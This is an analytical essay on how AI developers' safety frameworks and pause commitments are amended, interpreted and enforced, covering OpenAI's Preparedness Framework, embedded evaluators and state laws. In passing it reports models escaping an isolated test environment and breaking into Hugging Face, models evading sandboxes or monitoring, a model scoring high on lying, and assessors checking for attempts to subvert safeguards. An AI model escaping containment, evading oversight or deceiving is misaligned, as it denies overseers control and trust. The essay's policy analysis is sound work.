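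Version 2 was itself a large amendment. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps. The change was smaller than that suggests, because the 2023 rule applied to a model's score after safeguards. OpenAI came to regard rerunning capability tests on a protected model as a "flawed approach", and now judges the safeguards themselves. The method may be better, but the new standard is harder for outsiders to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, objected that OpenAI generally gave no level of assurance that its safeguards had to reach, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

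OpenAI also added an escape clause, under the heading "marginal risk", that lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune took the clause to mean that OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause does cover both High and Critical systems, but OpenAI wrote about adjusting safeguards and did not mention the halt on development.

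OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024. It applies only after a rival has acted, while Anthropic's applied as soon as a rival was "on track" to pass a threshold. However, the minimum protection OpenAI must keep depends on how careless the rival is. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with almost no protection, OpenAI can be "more protective" while doing very little. The main restraint is then OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk, and it would have an incentive to conclude that it adds little to that risk, the same incentive Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's exit.

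Rivals can also affect a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or having to make a special announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models.

### The rewrite of 2026

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. A model reached that level while OpenAI was still working on the update. On 18 August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the rewrite to models approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dated largely from 2023.

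Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of version 2 of the framework behind this designation.

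OpenAI had only "expected" to update the framework in time, so it did not break a promise by being late. But the clause requiring it to halt development is too loosely worded for an outsider to say with confidence whether OpenAI complied. By mid-August, OpenAI had paused a significant number of research workloads related to Astra or to cybersecurity, which is less than halting all development of the model. In September it described the safeguards it thought a Critical model needed. If "specified" is read literally, that description might be enough to end the halt.

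OpenAI's later statements extend the promise to earlier stages of a model's life. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offers guidelines, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify the practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The first review fills a gap, because Version 2 said little about internal use below the Critical level. But a company can depart from guidelines more easily than from a rule requiring it to "halt".

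It is also unclear who carries out the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties, citing California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI explains there that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had made a similar split, so readers now have to check two documents to learn what either company has promised. Gallagher complains that Anthropic's version for regulators defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

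By December, OpenAI was asking for rules that would also cover its competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every company should prove it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. Companies would make this if-then commitment jointly, so that a careful company would not fall behind by keeping it. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and does not commit OpenAI to anything if the other companies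 decline.

### What outsiders can check

Comparing frameworks is much easier than finding out whether companies follow them. METR's comparison establishes which policies contain a halting condition, but METR worked from published texts, which a company could ignore. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an update on the commitments it had made at the previous two summits. The update described internal processes that outsiders cannot see, but OpenAI chose what to include and assessed its own progress. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, which found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited and that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain.

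The Midas Project looks for contradictions between what a company has written and what it has released. It can read frameworks, system cards and benchmark scores, and put questions to a spokesperson, but it cannot see unpublished tests or how staff use a model inside the company. It selects cases because something looks wrong, so its findings don't show how often companies comply.

Gallagher groups the failures she found under evading, ignoring and changing the rules, and each charge needs different evidence. A company breaks a promise if it does what the text forbids while the text is in force. It amends a promise if it changes the text before acting, as OpenAI did in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026. It reads a promise narrowly if it keeps the text but interprets it to permit what it wants to do. Outsiders can at least see from an amendment that the promise has become weaker, whereas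 a narrow reading leaves the text looking as strong as before.

xAI comes closest to a plain breach. It published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, then a fuller one that August, six months after its own deadline for meeting the Seoul commitments. In the fuller version, as Gallagher describes it, xAI said it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the model was for coding, so the limit did not apply.

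This explanation is weak because xAI had adopted the limit to guard against loss of control, and Gallagher points out that this danger is arguably greater in a model that acts on a user's behalf than in one that only talks. xAI's best defence is the phrase "may utilize", but relying on it would mean admitting that the limit was optional. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she must mean a dishonesty rate, since she says it fell just below the limit. A score so close to the limit is suspicious, but it does not show that xAI trained the model to pass.

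Outsiders lack some of the facts needed to judge whether Google broke its promise of new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, which looks like a material increase.

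A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also run further safety tests and found the model safe to release. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers, perhaps correctly, that the new Deep Think had been running on that model all along. But in the passage she quotes, Google commits to evaluating an update, and Google says it did. Users clearly had no published account of the tests during those seven days.

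### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). However, OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but was treating it as High and activating the associated safeguards.

Under version 2 of the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse if the model is deployed externally, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or getting around their monitoring. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. Fortune (2026) reported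 on 10 February that, if so, the company might also have violated California's new AI safety law.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had already given this interpretation in the system card. According to Gallagher, it also acknowledged there that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, and it says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy.

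The condition that OpenAI relies on, long-range autonomy, appears in its framework's table of thresholds under risks, not under required safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI warned that models able to get past its sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise its ability to track all other risks. In the safeguards column, it required protection against misalignment.

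OpenAI's framework already allows for the argument that a model is safe because it lacks autonomy. An appendix lists several ways to show that a model is adequately safeguarded against misalignment, and one is to show through testing that it cannot act autonomously. OpenAI therefore had to demonstrate the absence of autonomy before relying on it. On the reading OpenAI gave in February, the safeguards become necessary only once autonomy is present. That reading has some basis, because the risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and a model that cannot act for long without direction is much less likely to do the harm described there. But OpenAI could not reliably test for autonomy, so under its reading, uncertainty about whether a model is autonomous counts in favour of going without the safeguards.

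Other readers understood the rule much as the Midas Project did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which predates the dispute, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. After the release, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the language was not ambiguous.

The Midas Project's charge is imprecise too. The disputed clause covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, not sales to customers, so releasing the model without misalignment safeguards did not in itself violate it. OpenAI would have violated it by using the model widely in-house without those safeguards. Such use was quite likely for a coding model at a software company, but outsiders could not see how OpenAI's staff used the model, and the framework did not define "large-scale."

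The critics' reading fits the text better. Whether OpenAI broke its promise also depends on how widely it used the model internally and what protections it had there. The public record does show that OpenAI read the rule narrowly and announced that reading in the system card for the model the rule would have constrained. OpenAI could have amended the framework first, through its own procedure, so that readers would have known the requirement had changed. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a developer releases a model.

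After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The incident involved different models, so it doesn't show what OpenAI was obliged to do in February. But the models had escaped from an isolated test environment, which is one of the dangers OpenAI had named in the risk column.

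In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, so a court could decide the case without interpreting the disputed clause.

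Outsiders may soon have better evidence about OpenAI's internal safeguards. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, that give them access to some of its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use and whether anyone could detect such attempts. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September.

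## What could make a promise to pause binding?

In September 2026, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, but the agreements OpenAI signed in November gave them less. He may well have meant it in September, since people often make a promise sincerely and then would rather not keep it when it falls due.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott use a flood plain as an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But if people build anyway, it then makes sense to protect them, and the government pays. Builders can predict this, so they ignore the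 announcement.

Thomas Schelling described the same difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagines a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim eagerly promises silence, but will have no reason to stay silent once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then believe the promise, because he could expose the victim for breaking it.

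A developer that promises to pause gets most of the benefit early. The promise attracts recruits who want to work somewhere careful, earns goodwill from officials, and sets a deadline that pushes the developer's own staff to build safeguards. The cost comes later, when the developer has a finished model to sell and a rival close behind.

### When a company keeps its word

A company that looks only to its own interests will keep a pause commitment if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as by delaying. Its loss from delay is the sales and ground it would lose to competitors, minus whatever it gains by waiting, such as a smaller chance of a ruinous accident. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, so this net loss can be large even when the public would be much better off if the company waited. Managers who care about the public may wait anyway,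 but because of that concern rather than the promise.

In a hypothetical example, a company has finished a model that would add $400 million a month in sales. A one-month delay would cost it those sales plus $100 million from customers who switch to a rival and stay there, or $500 million in all. A three-month delay would cost $1.2 billion in sales and, because more customers would leave, another $800 million, or $2 billion in all. If openly breaking its promise to pause would cost $1.5 billion in lost staff, customers and goodwill, the company will wait one month but not three.

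The same promise can therefore bind a company to a short delay but not a long one. This is unfortunate because the most serious gaps in safeguards may take the longest to fix. Karnofsky, for example, thought protecting model weights from state-backed attackers might require a pause of years.

The company also has cheaper options than openly breaking its promise. If it breaks the promise quietly and has an even chance of getting away with it, the expected cost falls to $750 million. If it can amend the promise first, publish its reasons and lose only $300 million in goodwill, it will do that rather than wait even one month. The company will wait only if the cost of the delay, D, is no greater than the cost of amending, A, and no greater than pB, where B is the cost of breaking the promise if people find out and p is the chance that they do. A heavier penalty for breaking the promise therefore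 won't make the company wait if amending costs less than the delay.

Developers can amend their promises easily, partly because outsiders may not notice. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had dropped its promise to define the ASL-4 tests in advance. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's main version history did not explicitly mention the change, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

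A company needs some power to amend its promise, because it will learn things. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", not hard to change every policy. But a company that merely wants to release its model will publish much the same explanation as one that has learned something, and may believe it. A notice period would help to distinguish the two. If a looser rule took effect only six months after publication, a company could still correct a mistake, but it could not easily rewrite the rule to release a model it had just finished.

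### Reputation and employees

So far, developers have relied mostly on reputation, which has some force, especially in hiring. Mowshowitz, reviewing a second essay by Amodei on pacing AI development, quotes him as saying that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies soon become more interested in it. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to act on its mission. The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work, though Amodei has an obvious interest in this account.

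The same mechanism works less well as a penalty. Unhappy researchers and customers have to compare the company with its rivals, so breaking a promise does it little harm if the rivals have promised less or broken promises of their own. The penalty also depends on the company caring about the future. A firm that expects to sell similar products for decades will protect its name, but one that thinks next year's model may decide who leads the industry has less reason to worry about its reputation afterwards.

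A company that wanted to bind itself more firmly could explain its pause commitment to its employees in plain terms and ask them to hold it to those terms. Unlike the public, employees can see what the company is doing with unreleased models, and it would be hard to replace many of them at once. But they need to know exactly what would count as a breach, because people rarely resign together over a disputed reading of a policy. They also need to be able to speak up. OpenAI, for instance, has a policy that forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns and recognises their right to report to government agencies.

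Anthropic came fairly close to this arrangement without formally adopting it. Its employees told Habryka to hold the company to its policy, and some told him they were ready to pause. The policy motivated staff enough to get classifiers built, but it did not preserve the pause commitment once the leadership decided that pausing was a bad idea and at least some employees had come to agree.

Employees may also oppose a pause, since many hold shares in their company and a long delay would cost them money too. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute was not about a pause commitment, but it showed that employees can defeat a board as well as a chief executive.

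### Boards, contracts and bonds

Economists' best-known remedy for time inconsistency is to give the decision to someone who is not tempted. Governments are tempted to let inflation rise before an election, so many leave interest rates to an independent central bank. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff developed the theory that a society can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

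A board or trust could help make a promise to pause binding if it had the power to stop a release and no financial stake in going ahead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot order a pause, and Anthropic's board, which might have enforced the company's pause commitment, approved its removal.

On paper, OpenAI has a stronger arrangement. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, published the terms on which she would not object to the company's restructuring. The terms gave a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, authority to halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's authority therefore does not depend on the wording of the Preparedness Framework, which the company can amend. But the committee is not required to use this authority, and it needs accurate information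 from the people whose work it would be stopping. Halting a release also does not address danger during training and testing.

A company could also bind itself with money. It might deposit $2 billion with a trustee and forfeit the deposit if it released a model before an agreed outsider had certified the safeguards. That would be enough to make a three-month delay worthwhile in the invented example. The company could not recover the money by amending its policy, because the terms would be in a contract with another party. On a smaller scale, the company could promise large customers a refund if it broke its safety framework. This would give someone outside the company a right to sue, which an ordinary public promise usually does not.

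No developer is known to have posted such a bond. One reason is that it would be expensive. Another is that a trustee can tell whether a company has released a model, but not whether its safeguards were adequate. With billions of dollars at stake, a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would become a lawsuit over wording. A bond would work better for a simple promise, such as no release before a specified assessor has finished testing, than for a promise to keep risk acceptable.

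### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and called on other developers to do the same. According to The Indian Express, the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They would check, among other things, whether the company follows the practices it claims to "at the level of nuts and bolts".

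In the condition above, an evaluator raises p, the chance that people find out about a broken promise. In the example, raising p from 50 to 90 percent would raise the expected cost of breaking the promise from $750 million to $1.35 billion. The company would then accept a delay costing $1 billion, which it would not have done at 50 percent, unless amending the promise cost less. Evaluators do much less to deter amendment, because a company amends its policy in public anyway.

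Anthropic was the first to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report published by NDTV. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

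These terms are fairly strong, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterward. The terms for METR also followed hard bargaining. NDTV notes that Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

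OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, but each assessor has its own agreement:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the access the two have agreed.
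- Apollo Research's team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site finding out how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating. It set out these terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
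- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz comments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new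 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both the criticism and OpenAI's reply.

These limits make a promise harder to enforce, because documents and logs often do not show what a company intended or which warnings it ignored. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but this claim rests on OpenAI's own footnote.

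Even with wider access, outside investigators may have more material than they can analyse themselves. Mother Jones also describes the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six people at Anthropic will face the same problem over a longer period.

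None of these agreements is mainly an audit of whether the company follows its safety framework. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest, since METR can report on the company's practices. If METR found that Anthropic had skipped a promised safeguard, it could publish that finding, but Anthropic would still decide whether to pause. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that publishes a damaging report may worry that it won't be invited back.

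### What the statutes require

A law could set a penalty that the company cannot waive. In 2026 the main candidates were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three require large developers to address catastrophic risk, but they let the developers decide much of what that involves.

| Law | Does it require a halt? | Must a company follow its own framework? | What happens when the company amends it? | Maximum penalty |
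|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Yes | It publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | Yes | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act (European Union) | Not automatically, but the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Companies that sign the code of practice agree to | Signatories send regulators the new version and a log of changes | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

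SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models past a certain scale must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's thresholds, its safeguards, and how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. If a company voluntarily includes a promise to pause, it is legally bound to keep that promise for as long as the promise stays in the framework. The law does not specify the thresholds or otherwise require a company to stop when a model crosses one.

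A company can remove the promise whenever it likes. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification, so the public may not learn of a weaker rule until the company is already using it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made a stricter commitment to publish any change before applying it. California's attorney general can enforce the duty to publish a justification, but the statute does not require the justification to be good.

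The maximum penalty is also far smaller than the cost of a delay. The invented company earns an extra $400 million a month from its new model, so it would make back a $1 million fine in less than two hours. Prosecutors might count several violations, but they would need 500 at the maximum rate to match the cost of a one-month delay. But an official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would also hurt it with customers, investors and courts, and that damage could easily exceed the fine.

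New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own policy allowed. It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the penalties and brought the text close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Even the original $30 million penalty equaled only about two days of the extra sales in the example, so the ban would have mattered more than the fine.

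The EU's AI Act has more force. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public safety. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though only on the European market, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its turnover. For the invented company, that maximum is $600 million, which is more than the cost of a one-month delay but much less than the $2 billion cost of a three-month delay, and regulators seldom impose the maximum.

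The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act, published in July 2025, contains something close to a pause commitment. Signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, but the European Commission's AI Office receives the full framework containing those criteria and can question it. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

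### False statements and the California suit

Laws against false statements cover conduct that a rule requiring developers to follow their frameworks may miss. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids the largest developers to mislead people about whether they are complying with their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's law also penalises false statements, and the EU can fine a provider for giving regulators misleading information.

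These rules apply most easily to claims about the present, such as "we monitor every test". A promise to pause next year is not false merely because the company later changes its mind. It is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, but that is hard to prove. A company takes a greater legal risk if it keeps advertising a promise after privately deciding to drop it.

California's suit against OpenAI will test how far older laws reach, since the caption of Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it removed safeguards from those models and missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The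 state's unfair-competition law covers "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), so Bonta can argue that a safety promise was deceptive without relying on a statute about AI.

The remedies sought in California's lawsuit against OpenAI could matter more than those in SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A fixed fine matters less as a company grows, but a company that must give up the profit from breaking a promise gains nothing by breaking it. OpenAI also could not rewrite a court order, as it can its own rules. Still, the model behind the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI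 never sold, so a court might struggle to find a profit to take away. Bonta's claims are allegations, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that it takes misalignment seriously and has responded openly.

Amodei wants federal legislation to go further than the state laws. His second essay calls for independently audited risk assessments and embedded evaluators. He argues that states should remain free to be stricter in most areas, and that complying with the legislation should not protect a company from ordinary liability for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but asks who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough. He thinks a determined company could satisfy the legislation's wording while ignoring its purpose.

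According to Mowshowitz, Amodei promises in the same essay to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. Amodei does not explain how he would know when this point had come. That makes the promise weaker than the one Anthropic withdrew in February, which at least set out tests and required safeguards in writing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among other things, the companies agreed to keep internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

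The accord may still affect what companies do, because a president can make life difficult for a company that embarrasses him. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI wrote that its embedded assessments "support our commitments" under the accord. But the accord also gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge of 12 September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the November agreements satisfy the accord, and he points out that OpenAI cited the accord and did not mention the pledge. He hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access, but for now it looks to him as if the company is retreating from the pledge.

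### The case against tying a company's hands

A binding promise is valuable only if it requires the right action, and a company may write it years before it knows what that action is. Rogoff argued that the best central banker dislikes inflation more than the public does but still responds to surprises, because someone who cared only about inflation would do harm in a crisis. AI developers face bigger surprises than central banks do and have had much less practice in writing rules.

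In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's old policy led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that they drew effort away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. He had helped set this priority himself. If a bond or a statute had required it, Anthropic would have found it even harder to change course.

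He also warns that people who must carry out a rule they think unreasonable may satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose, or turn against safety work in general. An exact rule makes it easier to satisfy only the wording, as the suspiciously narrow pass by xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking suggests, but a vague rule gives a company more room to find a reason to go ahead.

These objections apply more to detailed technical rules than to firm commitments in general. A developer could promise to admit an outside evaluator, publish the results and wait a fixed time before loosening a safeguard. That promise would not require anyone to predict which safeguards a model will need in three years. It would make avoiding a pause slower and more public, though it would not guarantee one.

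Penalties also affect what companies promise. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its framework but hardly at all for writing a weak one, so the safest course is to promise little. Some companies already seem to be protecting themselves this way. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The two documents may have an innocent explanation, since a legal filing has to cover points that a company's own policy need not. But a company that keeps its more ambitious promises out of the legal document can break them without violating its duty to follow its framework.

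Lawmakers could counter this by setting a minimum standard themselves, as New York's original bill did by banning the deployment of models that created an unreasonable risk. They would then need to decide what risk is unreasonable, which the companies have struggled to do. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than something none of them has tried. If the threat of penalties leads companies to promise and do less, lawmakers will have fewer existing practices to turn into requirements.

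## Does a promise to pause push a developer to understate risk?

Developers usually run the tests that could trigger their own pause commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" under Anthropic's old policy to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He was referring to two thresholds, CBRN-4 (the higher of Anthropic's thresholds for weapons) and AI R&D-5 (dramatic acceleration of AI research). He thought that declaring either one crossed would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop alone, which could have damaged the company badly and done the public little good. He adds that he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

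Karnofsky was in a good position to know because he reported to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who made these calls with the chief executive. But he also had a stake, since he had campaigned for a year to remove the pause commitment, and distorted assessment was one of his main arguments. Outsiders cannot check his account because he gives no example of a call that the pressure affected. Still, the account is unflattering to his employer, and company insiders seldom volunteer such information. His report of the pressure deserves more weight than his assurance that the calls were reasonable, because people who feel pressure are poor judges of how well they resisted it.

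### What an alarm costs

Pressure of this kind can change a company's findings without anyone lying. Suppose an assessor has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, and thinks the probability that it has is p. Wrongly declaring a crossing causes a loss of C, and missing a real one causes a loss of L. Declaring a crossing therefore has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and not declaring one has an expected loss of p × L. She should declare a crossing when p is greater than C/(C + L).

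Let L be 100. If a crossing only requires the company to switch on filters it has already built, C might be 5, and the assessor should declare a crossing whenever p is above 5/105, or about 0.05. If a crossing requires a long pause, C might be 300, and the cut-off rises to 300/400, or 0.75. With the same evidence in both cases, an assessor who thinks p is 0.4 will declare a crossing in the first but not in the second.

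She is honest both times, but her readers learn less than they think. They take "not crossed" as a fact about the model, but they can infer only that p was below an undisclosed cut-off.

The formula understates the problem for a company facing a pause, because it counts C only when the alarm is false. The company loses the same sales when the alarm is true. If a pause costs C either way and prevents L, the company gains from declaring a crossing only when p × L is greater than C. If C is 300 and L is 100, the company would never declare a crossing, even if it were certain that one had happened.

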